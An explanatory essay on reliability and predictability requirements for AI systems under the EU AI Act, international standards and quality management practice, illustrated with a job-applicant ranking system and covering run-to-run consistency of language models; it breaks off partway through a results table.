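# Reliable and predictable AI systems: technical requirements, quality management standards and proof of compliance

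## Background: requirements on the system and requirements on its provider

An AI system is reliable and predictable when people can count on it to do its stated job consistently and can tell beforehand where it will go wrong. Lawmakers and standards bodies pursue this aim through two kinds of requirements. Product requirements concern what the system does, such as how often it errs, whether it gives the same answer twice, and how it handles unusual input. Process requirements concern how the organisation behind the system works, such as who may approve a release, which tests staff run first, what records they keep, and how they handle complaints. The EU's 2024 AI Act contains both. Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness, and Article 17 covers the quality management system (QMS), which is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to make sure its products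 meet requirements.

To check the requirements on an AI system, someone has to run it and examine its outputs. An inspector checks the requirements on its provider by reading documents and interviewing staff, and may find every procedure in order without seeing the system run. Manufacturing has long faced the problem of how far evidence about a producer's procedures can replace tests of the product. The problem is harder with machine learning, where developers fit a model to data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule.

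### A system that ranks job applicants

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. For example, a company that sells its own software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer. The employer enters a job description, and applicants upload their CVs and fill in a form. The system scores each applicant and gives the recruiter a ranked list. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 files, the other 380 are rejected without a human considering their applications. The AI Act classifies such software as a high-risk AI system, so the Act's main product requirements apply to it.

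Suppose the system scores the same CV a little differently each time. An applicant near the cut comes 18th on one run and 27th on the next, so her interview depends on which run the recruiter opens. Another applicant has laid out his CV in two columns, and the software skips the column with his last job, lowering his score for a reason unrelated to his work. A recruiter who knew that two-column CVs cause trouble could read those by hand, but otherwise she can't tell which low scores deserve a second look. The applicants see only the rejection, and the employer seldom learns of the mistake because the people it turns away never get to show how they would have done the job.

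### "Technical robustness and safety"

The European name for this group of concerns comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel set up by the European Commission. In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018, the group said that trustworthy AI needs an ethical purpose and must be "technically robust and reliable", because people with good intentions can still do harm if their technique is poor. The group received more than 500 comments on the draft and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page lists "technical robustness and safety" as the second of seven requirements.

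The requirement has four parts, which PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection and research ethics, uses to organise its own guidance:

- **Resilience to attack and security.** An applicant who hides keywords in white text on a white page should gain nothing by it.
- **A fallback plan and general safety.** When the software cannot read a file, the file goes to a recruiter and not to the bottom of the list.
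- **Accuracy.** The scores should track how well people fit the job.
- **Reliability and reproducibility.** The system should go on working as intended, and a repeated run should give the same behaviour.

The group tried out a list of assessment questions with volunteers from June to December 2019 and published the result as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). ALTAI moved fallback plans from general safety to reliability and reproducibility. This makes some sense, because what an applicant loses when the software fails depends on what happens to the file next. ALTAI is a self-assessment, so the provider or deployer both asks and answers the questions. Part of the list became law only with the AI Act.

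### Six properties, and where the definitions part ways

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Closeness of outputs to the true values, or to values people accept as true | Of 100 applicants whom expert recruiters would shortlist, the system puts 90 in its top group |
| Reliability | Performing as required, repeatedly, over a stated period and under stated conditions | The error rate stays below the agreed limit through a three-month hiring round |
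| Consistency | Giving the same outcome when someone runs the same task again under the same conditions | A CV that goes in twice in one afternoon gets the same score both times |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance when inputs or operating conditions change | A scanned CV scores the same as its text version |
| Predictability | The degree to which one can tell in advance on which cases a system will succeed or fail | The recruiter knows that the system misjudges CVs with long career breaks |
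| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency of success | Of the applicants to whom the system gives an 80% chance of being qualified, about 80% are |

Standards bodies do not all use these terms in the same way, and the differences affect how much assurance a provider's claim gives. This is clearest for robustness. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish many of the international standards on AI. Their quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023), treats robustness as part of reliability. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system can keep its level of correctness "under any circumstances", including unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs. The same list of circumstances includes environmental conditions "encompassing generalization, resilience,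 reliability", so reliability is both the category that contains robustness and part of the definition of robustness.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, instead puts robustness beside reliability and ties reliability to the conditions of expected use. A robust system should perform steadily and, in an unexpected setting, also behave in ways that limit harm to people. Under ISO/IEC 25059, a provider that calls its ranking software "reliable" has therefore promised decent results even on garbled and hostile CVs, whereas under NIST's definition it has promised them only for the CVs it expects.

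No test can show that a system is robust under "any circumstances". NIST prefers "a variety of circumstances", which a provider can list and test. ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft standard on statistical robustness tests for neural networks (ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3), keep "any" in the definition but have developers start by listing the disturbances that the system should withstand. The draft also distinguishes robustness from stability, which means that the output does not change at all under a specified disturbance. For example, a new typeface should not change an applicant's score. Other changes to the input may legitimately change the output, in which case the developer has to specify by how much.

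Definitions of reliability also differ on whether they include a period of time. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a comparison of international definitions by a working group of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", without any period. NIST's definition includes one, as does a draft from BIS, the Indian standards bureau. The BIS draft separates reliability from testing on this ground. A test establishes whether outputs match what the tester expected, while reliability is an estimate, from test results and failure logs, of how confidently one can expect failure-free working over a given period. A definition that includes a period seems right for hiring software, because a good test result in January is weak evidence about September if the vacancies and the applicants have changed in between.

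In the international vocabulary, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 defines predictability more loosely than the table does, as a property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The committee adapted this wording from an earlier report, where the assumptions concerned personal data and its processing. Under this definition, a recruiter who correctly assumes that nine scores in ten are sound has made a reliable assumption, even though she cannot tell which scores are unsound.

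The international vocabulary is less helpful for the other terms. The committee defines consistency as freedom from contradiction among documents or parts of a system, which does not cover repeated runs. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* comes closer with a concept from measurement science, the precision of repeated measurements that the same operator takes with the same equipment within a short time, expressed as a standard deviation. The calibration row in the committee's matrix is empty.

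NIST's definition of accuracy allows a system's output to be compared with "values accepted as being true", and in hiring there is seldom anything better. Nobody knows the true ranking of 400 applicants, so a provider compares the output with an accepted substitute, such as recruiters' past choices. A system that is accurate by this measure reproduces those choices, including the mistakes. NIST asks that accuracy figures always come with a description of the test method and with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. ISO/IEC use the term "functional correctness" and acknowledge that machine-learning systems do not usually achieve it in every case, because some rate of error is normal for them. "No errors" is therefore not a sensible product requirement for such a system, and someone has to decide how many errors, and of which kind, are acceptable.

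### Verification and validation

Once the requirements are set, two checks follow. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that the system meets its specified requirements. Validation means confirming that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 also give the engineers' shorthand that verification shows the system "was built right" and validation shows that "the right system" was built.

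Suppose the specification for the ranking software requires it to extract years of experience correctly from 98 CVs in 100. The provider tests it on 1,000 CVs, finds 985 correct, and has verified that requirement. But if years of experience are a poor predictor of job performance, the software is still unsuitable for choosing staff. Validation has to start from the intended purpose, that is, the use, context and conditions that the provider states for the system. *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft European quality management standard for AI providers from the joint European committee CEN/CLC JTC 21, defines validation as verification against requirements that are adequate for an intended purpose. It gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory can also validate for human blood serum. Similarly, a provider that has validated its software on applications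 for office jobs in Germany would need to validate it again before selling it for nursing posts in Spain.

Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for a stage of model development in which they compare versions of a model on a reserved set of data. The committee warns that this is not directly related to validation in the sense above, and a provider can do a great deal of it without validating the system in that sense at all.

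Providers can obtain objective evidence without running the system. CEN/CLC JTC 21 accepts the results of tests and inspections, as well as alternative calculations and document reviews. For risks to fundamental rights, it adds consultation with people the system may affect and trials under real-world conditions. Providers that report having verified their software may therefore have measured its behaviour or mostly reviewed their own documents.

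### From inspecting goods to inspecting suppliers

The idea of judging a product by its maker's procedures comes from military purchasing. After the Second World War, the US armed forces had many separate product specifications to enforce, and inspecting every delivery in detail took a lot of labour. Marash recalls in *What's Good for Defense…* that the Department of Defense issued its first quality system standard, MIL-Q-9858, in 1959, under which evaluating a contractor's procedures and practices would replace part of the detailed inspection of its products. Marash, then a young statistician at a shipyard that built nuclear submarines, was given the job of complying because nobody there had faced such a requirement before. By 1961 the yard was auditing its own processes for the Navy's ballistic missile programme.

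The model spread because it cut inspection work. According to the National Research Council's *Elements of ISO 9000* (1998), NATO adopted the provisions in 1968, the British defence ministry followed in 1970, and the British Standards Institution turned them into BS 5750, the first commercial standard of the kind, in 1979. The University of Plymouth's *Quality Management and Safety Engineering* course explains that in civilian industry each customer at first audited each supplier, and that as the practice grew, firms needed a single certificate that all their customers would accept. ISO issued the ISO 9000 series in 1987, with ISO 9001 as its most comprehensive set of requirements. More than a million organisations in 189 countries now use ISO 9001, according to ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*, a notice of the new edition that replaces the 2015 edition.

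Some industries have their own management standards, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices and ISO 22000 for food safety. The AI counterparts are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and EN 18286, which European committee members drafted for providers under the AI Act.

The National Research Council gives a reason why good procedures should make good products. When a firm writes its processes down, it discovers steps that different people carry out in different ways. Making those steps uniform reduces variation in the output. Records of decisions and their supporting data then let the firm trace faults and correct them. This reasoning is persuasive for a production line, where much of the variation comes from how people and machines carry out the steps. It applies only partly to the ranking software, because a provider can train and release every version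 in exactly the same way and still have a model that misreads a kind of CV that was rare in its training data.

Most modern management standards organise the work as a plan-do-check-act cycle, which goes back to the statisticians Walter Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming. For the ranking software one round might go like this:

1. **Plan.** The provider sets a target, say that 99 CVs in 100 get the same score when staff submit them twice, and decides who will test this and how.
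2. **Do.** The team builds the release and runs the test.
3. **Check.** Managers compare the result with the target, and internal auditors look at whether the team followed the procedure.
4. **Act.** If only 95 CVs in 100 pass, the team finds the cause, removes it and changes the procedure so that the fault does not come back. The next round starts from there.

A provider that aimed for 80 instead of 99 and reached it would have followed the four steps just as faithfully, because the cycle does not set the target. ISO 9001 ties the target to customer and legal requirements, so if these include nothing definite about repeated scores, the provider chooses it.

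### Who writes, who certifies, who accredits

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, whose experts draft standards in technical committees. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way, and the standards they write at the Commission's request to support EU law are called harmonised standards. None of these organisations checks compliance. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and IAF, the international association of accreditors, explains that ISO does not audit or certify and has no control over those who do.

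Certification bodies audit an organisation and, if satisfied, issue a certificate that its management system meets the standard. A certification body can apply to a national accreditation body, which assesses whether it is competent to certify. ISO/IEC 17021 sets requirements for certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 17011 sets them for accreditation bodies. The accreditation bodies' association, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), has closed, and a new body has held its role since 1 January 2026. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, describes the new body as the single international authority on accreditation.

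In this arrangement, the accreditor examines the certifier, which examines the provider's management system. The provider still tests the ranking software, unless a customer or a law requires someone else to do it.

IAF and ISO expect an organisation certified to ISO 9001 to deliver conforming products consistently, but they stress that the standard sets requirements for the management system, not the products, and that a certificate does not ensure that every product conforms. Their *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, which covers food, adds that a certified firm may still have to recall products it has sold. In a discussion published by Quality Digest, the quality specialist Jack West doubted that anyone had ever naively believed a system would guarantee conforming products. As he remembered it, the intention was to let buyers and regulators use the QMS as one part of a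 scheme for assessing the product.

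## What the EU AI Act requires of systems and their providers

The AI Act gives the QMS roughly the role that West described, as one part of a scheme that also sets requirements for the product. Article 9, on risk management, links the product requirements of Article 15 to the QMS of Article 17. It requires the provider to analyse the system's risks, and that analysis determines how accurate and robust the system has to be. Lawmakers wrote Article 15 as an essential requirement, which states the result a product must achieve but not the technical means of achieving it. None of the three articles sets a numerical threshold.

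### Article 15: the system

Article 15(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*. An error rate that is acceptable in 2028 may therefore be too high in 2031 if the technology has improved.

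The Act does not define accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes from the Act's rules on technical documentation that a provider should measure accuracy in at least two ways, overall and separately for the groups of people the system will assess. The provider chooses the metric, and a high score on one metric can hide a serious failure. Suppose that 20 of 400 job applicants are well qualified. Software that shortlists nobody classifies the other 380 correctly, so its accuracy is 95%, although it finds none of the qualified applicants.

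The choice of metric also affects how robust a system appears. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and disturbed test data. Suppose the software shortlists 20 people, and picks 16 of the 20 qualified applicants from text files but only 10 from scans of the same CVs. The share of qualified applicants it finds falls from 80% to 50%. It makes 8 errors on the text files (4 qualified people left out and 4 others let in) and 20 on the scans, so overall accuracy falls only from 98% to 95%, and a provider could call the software robust. Nolte and colleagues want more research on this kind of "robustness hacking".

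The Act does not define "consistently" either. One option, which Nolte and colleagues take from machine-learning research, is to measure the variance of a metric over time. Software with an accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96% in three successive months has the same mean as software with 90%, 95% and 100%, but a much lower variance (0.7 against 16.7). Some variation is unavoidable, and the Act does not specify how much is too much. An individual applicant can also learn little from a steady average, since software can be 95% accurate every month and still score the same CV differently on each run. The relevant period is unclear too, because Article 15 refers to a system's "lifecycle" and Article 12 to its "lifetime", and the Act defines neither word.

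The second paragraph directs the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no deadline and does not oblige providers to use the results. The third paragraph requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, where Recital 74 urges them to avoid misleading statements. The 95% accuracy figure for software that shortlists nobody would be true but misleading, and an employer could notice this only if the instructions also gave a second metric.

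The fourth paragraph requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within the system or its surroundings. Taken alone, this would be stricter than an "appropriate level". Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating the stricter phrase as the meaning of "appropriate" for robustness, while still weighing it against the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's other requirements. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the paragraph does not make such plans compulsory. With the ranking software, for example, the recruiter might get an unranked list if the scoring service breaks down. The provider decides how many files may fail before the backup takes over.

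The same paragraph has a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If the ranking software keeps learning from hiring results, it receives data on the people it ranked highly and almost none on the rest. A group it underrates gets few interviews, and so produces few good results that could correct the scores. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The rule does not mention systems whose models stay fixed after release, but Nolte and colleagues point out that these can change their surroundings too. For example, applicants may find out which phrases score well and rewrite their CVs, so the provider's old test results no longer show how the software performs. Nolte and colleagues think the general duty in the first paragraph may still require providers to deal with such effects.

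The last paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists the following:

- data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has designed to cause a mistake, such as a CV with hidden keywords
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data
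- "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning, which Nolte and colleagues would limit to flaws that let an attacker exploit weaknesses specific to AI

The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, and providers are not expected to foresee every attack. This paragraph of the Act refers only to technical solutions, so it is unclear whether it also covers organisational ones, such as limiting which employees can edit the training data.

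All these duties apply to the whole system, whereas machine-learning research mostly tests models. In the case of the applicant with the two-column CV, the model may score the text it receives correctly, while the component that extracts text from the file is at fault. Good results for the model on clean text would be little evidence of how this applicant fares. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider has to assess each component separately and then work out the performance of the whole system.

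Article 15 mentions neither reliability nor predictability. Its requirement that systems perform consistently throughout their lifecycle covers much of what reliability means, but no requirement in the article corresponds to predictability. However, a recital to the 2026 amendments, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address. In practice, a recruiter who wants to know which CVs the software misjudges depends on what the provider finds in its risk analysis and passes on.

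### Article 9: how the provider arrives at a level

The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes risk management as a continuous process over the system's entire lifecycle. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and only those that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. For the ranking software the process might run as follows:

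1. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks. Its software gives low scores to CVs with long career breaks, and because more women than men interrupt their careers to raise children, this may amount to discrimination.
2. It estimates how often this happens and how much harm it does, including under foreseeable misuse. Recruiters may read only the top 20 files even if the instructions tell them to read more.
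3. It takes measures, starting with the design. It retrains the model, then adds a control that sends CVs with long breaks to a recruiter, and finally warns employers about the remaining weakness.
4. It fixes metrics and thresholds and tests the software against them before release. It might require that 90% of qualified applicants reach the top group, and that the figure for applicants with career breaks be at most three percentage points lower.
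5. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.
6. After release it evaluates data from actual use for further risks, and revises the analysis.

In the fourth step, Article 9 makes the Act's open wording somewhat more concrete by requiring testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A provider therefore cannot lawfully run its tests first and then declare the results appropriate. It chooses the metrics and thresholds itself, as it does in the plan-do-check-act cycle. A market surveillance authority could object that a 90% threshold is too low for hiring, but the Act contains no figure to support the objection.

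For the fifth step, Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges. Since the provider runs the process, the judgement falls to the provider first. During the negotiations on the Act, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* supported amendments by the European Parliament that limited the duty to what is reasonable and acceptable, because they would make the burden more proportionate. Both ideas are in the final text. Providers therefore do not have to try to eliminate every risk, but "acceptable" is open-ended, as "appropriate" already was.

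Article 9 also allows for trade-offs, as it calls for an appropriate balance between measures that serve different requirements. Some machine-learning studies have found that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, while others dispute that the two goals conflict. A provider whose software loses one percentage point of accuracy on clean CVs but gains ten on scans may well be right to accept this trade-off, especially if many applicants send scans. The provider should be able to show the figures it used to make the decision.

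### Article 17: the provider

The QMS must consist of written policies, procedures and instructions and cover at least thirteen aspects. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 17* page lists them as points (a) to (m), which fall into four groups by function.

| Function | What the QMS must contain | Example for the ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Legal planning | A strategy for complying with the Act and managing modifications (a); the standards and other specifications to apply, and other means where standards leave gaps (e) | A rule on which model updates need a new conformity assessment |
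| Design, testing and data | Procedures for design and design verification (b); for development, quality control and quality assurance (c); for tests before, during and after development, with their frequency (d); and for data management (f) | A test on scanned CVs before each release, and instructions for the people who label training data |
| Risk and follow-up | The risk management system under Article 9 (g); post-market monitoring (h); reporting of serious incidents (i) | A channel through which recruiters report scores that look wrong |
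| Organisation | Communication with authorities, customers and others (j); record-keeping (k); resources, including security of supply (l); an accountability framework for managers and staff (m) | A named manager who approves releases, and a plan in case a supplier withdraws the language model inside the product |

Point (d) requires test procedures and a test schedule, but no pass thresholds. Point (g) adds these by making the Article 9 process part of the QMS. An auditor who examines the QMS can therefore find out which thresholds the provider set, when it set them and whether staff ran the tests. To check whether 90% of qualified applicants reach the top group, the auditor would have to look at the test data or run the software.

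The opening words of Article 17 make a stronger connection by requiring a QMS "that ensures compliance with this Regulation". Read literally, this means that a provider whose system falls below the appropriate level under Article 15 has also failed Article 17, even if it has all thirteen procedures in place. By contrast, a firm certified to ISO 9001 may deliver the occasional faulty product without losing its certificate. It is uncertain how far authorities will press the literal reading. That reading is also weaker than it seems, because the provider's own procedures help determine the appropriate level.

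A provider may match the effort it puts into its QMS to the size of its organisation. Under the 2026 amendments, this applies in particular to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups, and to small mid-cap enterprises, which have outgrown the SME definition. SMEs without partner or linked enterprises may also fulfil certain QMS elements in a simplified way, an option previously open only to microenterprises. The Commission has yet to issue guidelines specifying these elements. A bank or insurer subject to EU financial services law can satisfy Article 17 by following that law's governance rules, except for the requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

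It makes sense to scale a QMS's paperwork to the provider's size, since a firm with eight employees doesn't need a committee to approve each release. But size is a poor guide to risk, because the same firm can sell software that scores a million applicants a year. Article 17 therefore requires every provider, whatever its size, to keep the degree of rigour and level of protection needed for a compliant system. The simplified route also leaves the requirements on the system itself unchanged.

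### The dispute over open-ended wording

Defenders of the open wording can point to the range of systems the Act covers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as high-risk uses alongside CV-sorting software, and no single error rate would suit them all. Technology also changes faster than legislation. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, observes in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that many techniques go from the laboratory into products very quickly. A limit set in 2024 might by now be very easy to meet for some tasks. A requirement that follows the state of the art can become stricter without a new vote in Parliament.

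Critics reply that someone still has to choose the metrics and thresholds that lawmakers avoided setting. The EU leaves this technical detail to the committees that write its harmonised standards, and providers that follow those standards receive a presumption of conformity. But the Joint Research Centre expects that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants them to set criteria for choosing instead, so that providers can show their choices are appropriate. Much of the decision therefore passes to the provider, which has a commercial interest in a low threshold and a metric that makes its system look good.

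The criticism is strongest where the choice is about values, such as how many qualified people the software may turn away and whether it may turn away qualified women more often than qualified men. Engineers can measure both rates, but they can't determine from their technical expertise which rates a society should tolerate. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission demands measures to include small firms and societal groups as well as large companies, which helps somewhat. But more parties then have to agree, and the Joint Research Centre reports that reaching consensus has often been difficult and has caused delays.

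The case against one number for all high-risk AI seems convincing, but it does not apply to numbers for a single use. A standard for recruitment software could name the metrics every provider must report and set a minimum for each, and the committee could revise it every few years. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to define the required levels, but warn that standards can also fall behind the technology. Defined levels would also help providers, because at present a firm that settles on 90% in good faith cannot be sure that an authority will agree.

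*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the EU's approach with American reliance on voluntary guidelines. The best known of these is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. The framework lists "valid and reliable" as the first characteristic of trustworthy AI and the basis for the others. It defines a "safe" system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Like the AI Act, it calls for organisations to measure these properties in the context of use and sets no thresholds. It also leaves organisations to decide how much risk to tolerate. The framework does not oblige US providers to follow it, whereas Article 15 binds every provider of a high-risk system on the EU market once it applies. NIST is revising the framework.

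### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 15 was to apply to the ranking software from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards meant to explain it. In October 2026 they published a standard on quality management, but the rest, including those on accuracy and robustness, were still in development.

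Parliament and Council responded with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which they adopted on 8 July 2026 and which entered into force on 27 July. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give two main reasons for the changes, the late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Together these had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from two dates:

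- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. This is a delay of 16 months.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already come under EU product legislation listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. This is a delay of a year.

The amendment leaves the wording of Articles 9 and 15 unchanged. Apart from the relief for smaller firms, the changes that affect them concern overlaps with other laws. The AI Act now states that a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule. The Commission may also limit the AI Act's requirements for products where other EU legislation already gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

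The amendments also clarify what happens to systems already on the market, which for software may matter as much as the new dates. If the provider lawfully sells the first copy of its ranking software before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. The requirements apply only once the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a city council's recruitment software, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

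Software providers update their products constantly, and the amended text does not specify how much retraining amounts to a significant change of design. The rule could also discourage repairs. For example, a provider that knows its software skips the second column of a CV might put off a thorough redesign because it would bring the whole product under the Act.

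## Consistency from one run to the next

The simplest way to check the consistency that Article 15 requires is to give the system the same input several times and compare the results. Conventional software, such as a program that adds up years of experience from a form, usually gives the same result every time. Ranking software built on a language model may give different results, even after its provider has turned off random sampling.

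### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same CV should always get the same assessment, but in practice it often doesn't because of how computers add numbers.

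Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, has too many digits and is rounded. The rounding error depends on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that adding eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

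Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in a language model's results from one run to the next to changes in the server's workload. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. The order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The lab rejects the common explanation that results vary because graphics chips run many calculations side by side and may finish them in a different order each time. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

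A rounding difference has no visible effect unless two tokens are almost equally probable. Then it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too. In September 2025 the company sent the model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were the same until the 103rd token, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

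Batch-invariant kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 55 with the batch-invariant ones. An improved kernel for one of the operations reduced the time to 42 seconds, still 62% more than with the ordinary kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which builds on this work, reports a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models. A provider that scores CVs overnight could easily accept that slowdown.

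Given this experiment, an auditor can't accept a temperature of zero in the specification as proof that scores are repeatable. A provider that rents its model from another company may be unable to change the kernels. Even if it can, results are identical only on the same hardware and software versions, so moving to new servers may change some scores.

However, 80 different texts can all give the same verdict. Most applicants will not mind if the software words its assessment differently on each run, as long as the score and the shortlist stay the same. To find out whether they do, the provider has to count how often the score or the shortlist changes between runs.

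### Counting successes over repeated runs

When a tester runs every task *k* times, pass@k is the share of tasks on which the system succeeds at least once, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds every time. If the runs are independent and a task's success rate is *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k and the chance of succeeding every time is p^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five versions of some code and keep the one that works. Pass^k is the better guide for a service that gets a single attempt at each customer's request.

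Outcome consistency measures how much runs of the same task agree, regardless of whether they are right or wrong. If a task succeeds with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives (2p − 1)², and outcome consistency is the mean of that figure over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

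Two imaginary systems show why accuracy alone is not enough:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always solves 8 tasks in 10 and never the other 2 | Solves every task 80% of the time |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 0.80 | More than 0.99 |
| Pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A benchmark that runs each task once would rate System A and System B about equally, but their errors call for different remedies. Repeating a task does not help with System A, but the staff who work with it can learn which tasks it fails and do those themselves. Any answer from System B may be wrong, but repeating the task helps. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote over five independent runs of System B would be right about 94% of the time.

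Outcome consistency is practical in hiring, where the true ranking is unknown, because it can be calculated without a correct answer. The provider can let *p* be the share of runs in which an applicant reaches the top 20. An applicant who reaches the top 20 in three out of five runs scores only 0.04.

The average over all applicants can still mislead. Suppose 10 applicants always make the shortlist of 20, 370 never do, and the other 20 each make it half the time. Chance then decides half the places, yet outcome consistency is 0.95, because the 370 clear rejections dominate the average. A provider should therefore report a separate figure for applicants near the cut.

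Measuring outcome consistency over only a few runs also overstates it on average, though more runs shrink the error. With five runs, a system whose true success rate on every task is 80% will often succeed all five times by luck, so its measured consistency averages about 0.49 instead of 0.36. Even a system whose success on every task is a coin toss averages 0.2 instead of 0.

### The Princeton study of AI agents

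The fullest measurements of this kind concern AI agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, defines twelve metrics for four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and car safety: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The study uses "reliability" to cover all four, and "safety" to mean only that failures stay rare and limited in their harm.

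The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web or reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

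Each agent did every task five times. The temperature was set to zero, except for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and don't let users change the temperature. The team also gave the agents five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the record of its work for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount.

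The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over the two benchmarks. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Types of action | The agent takes the same kinds of steps each time | 0.77–0.90 |
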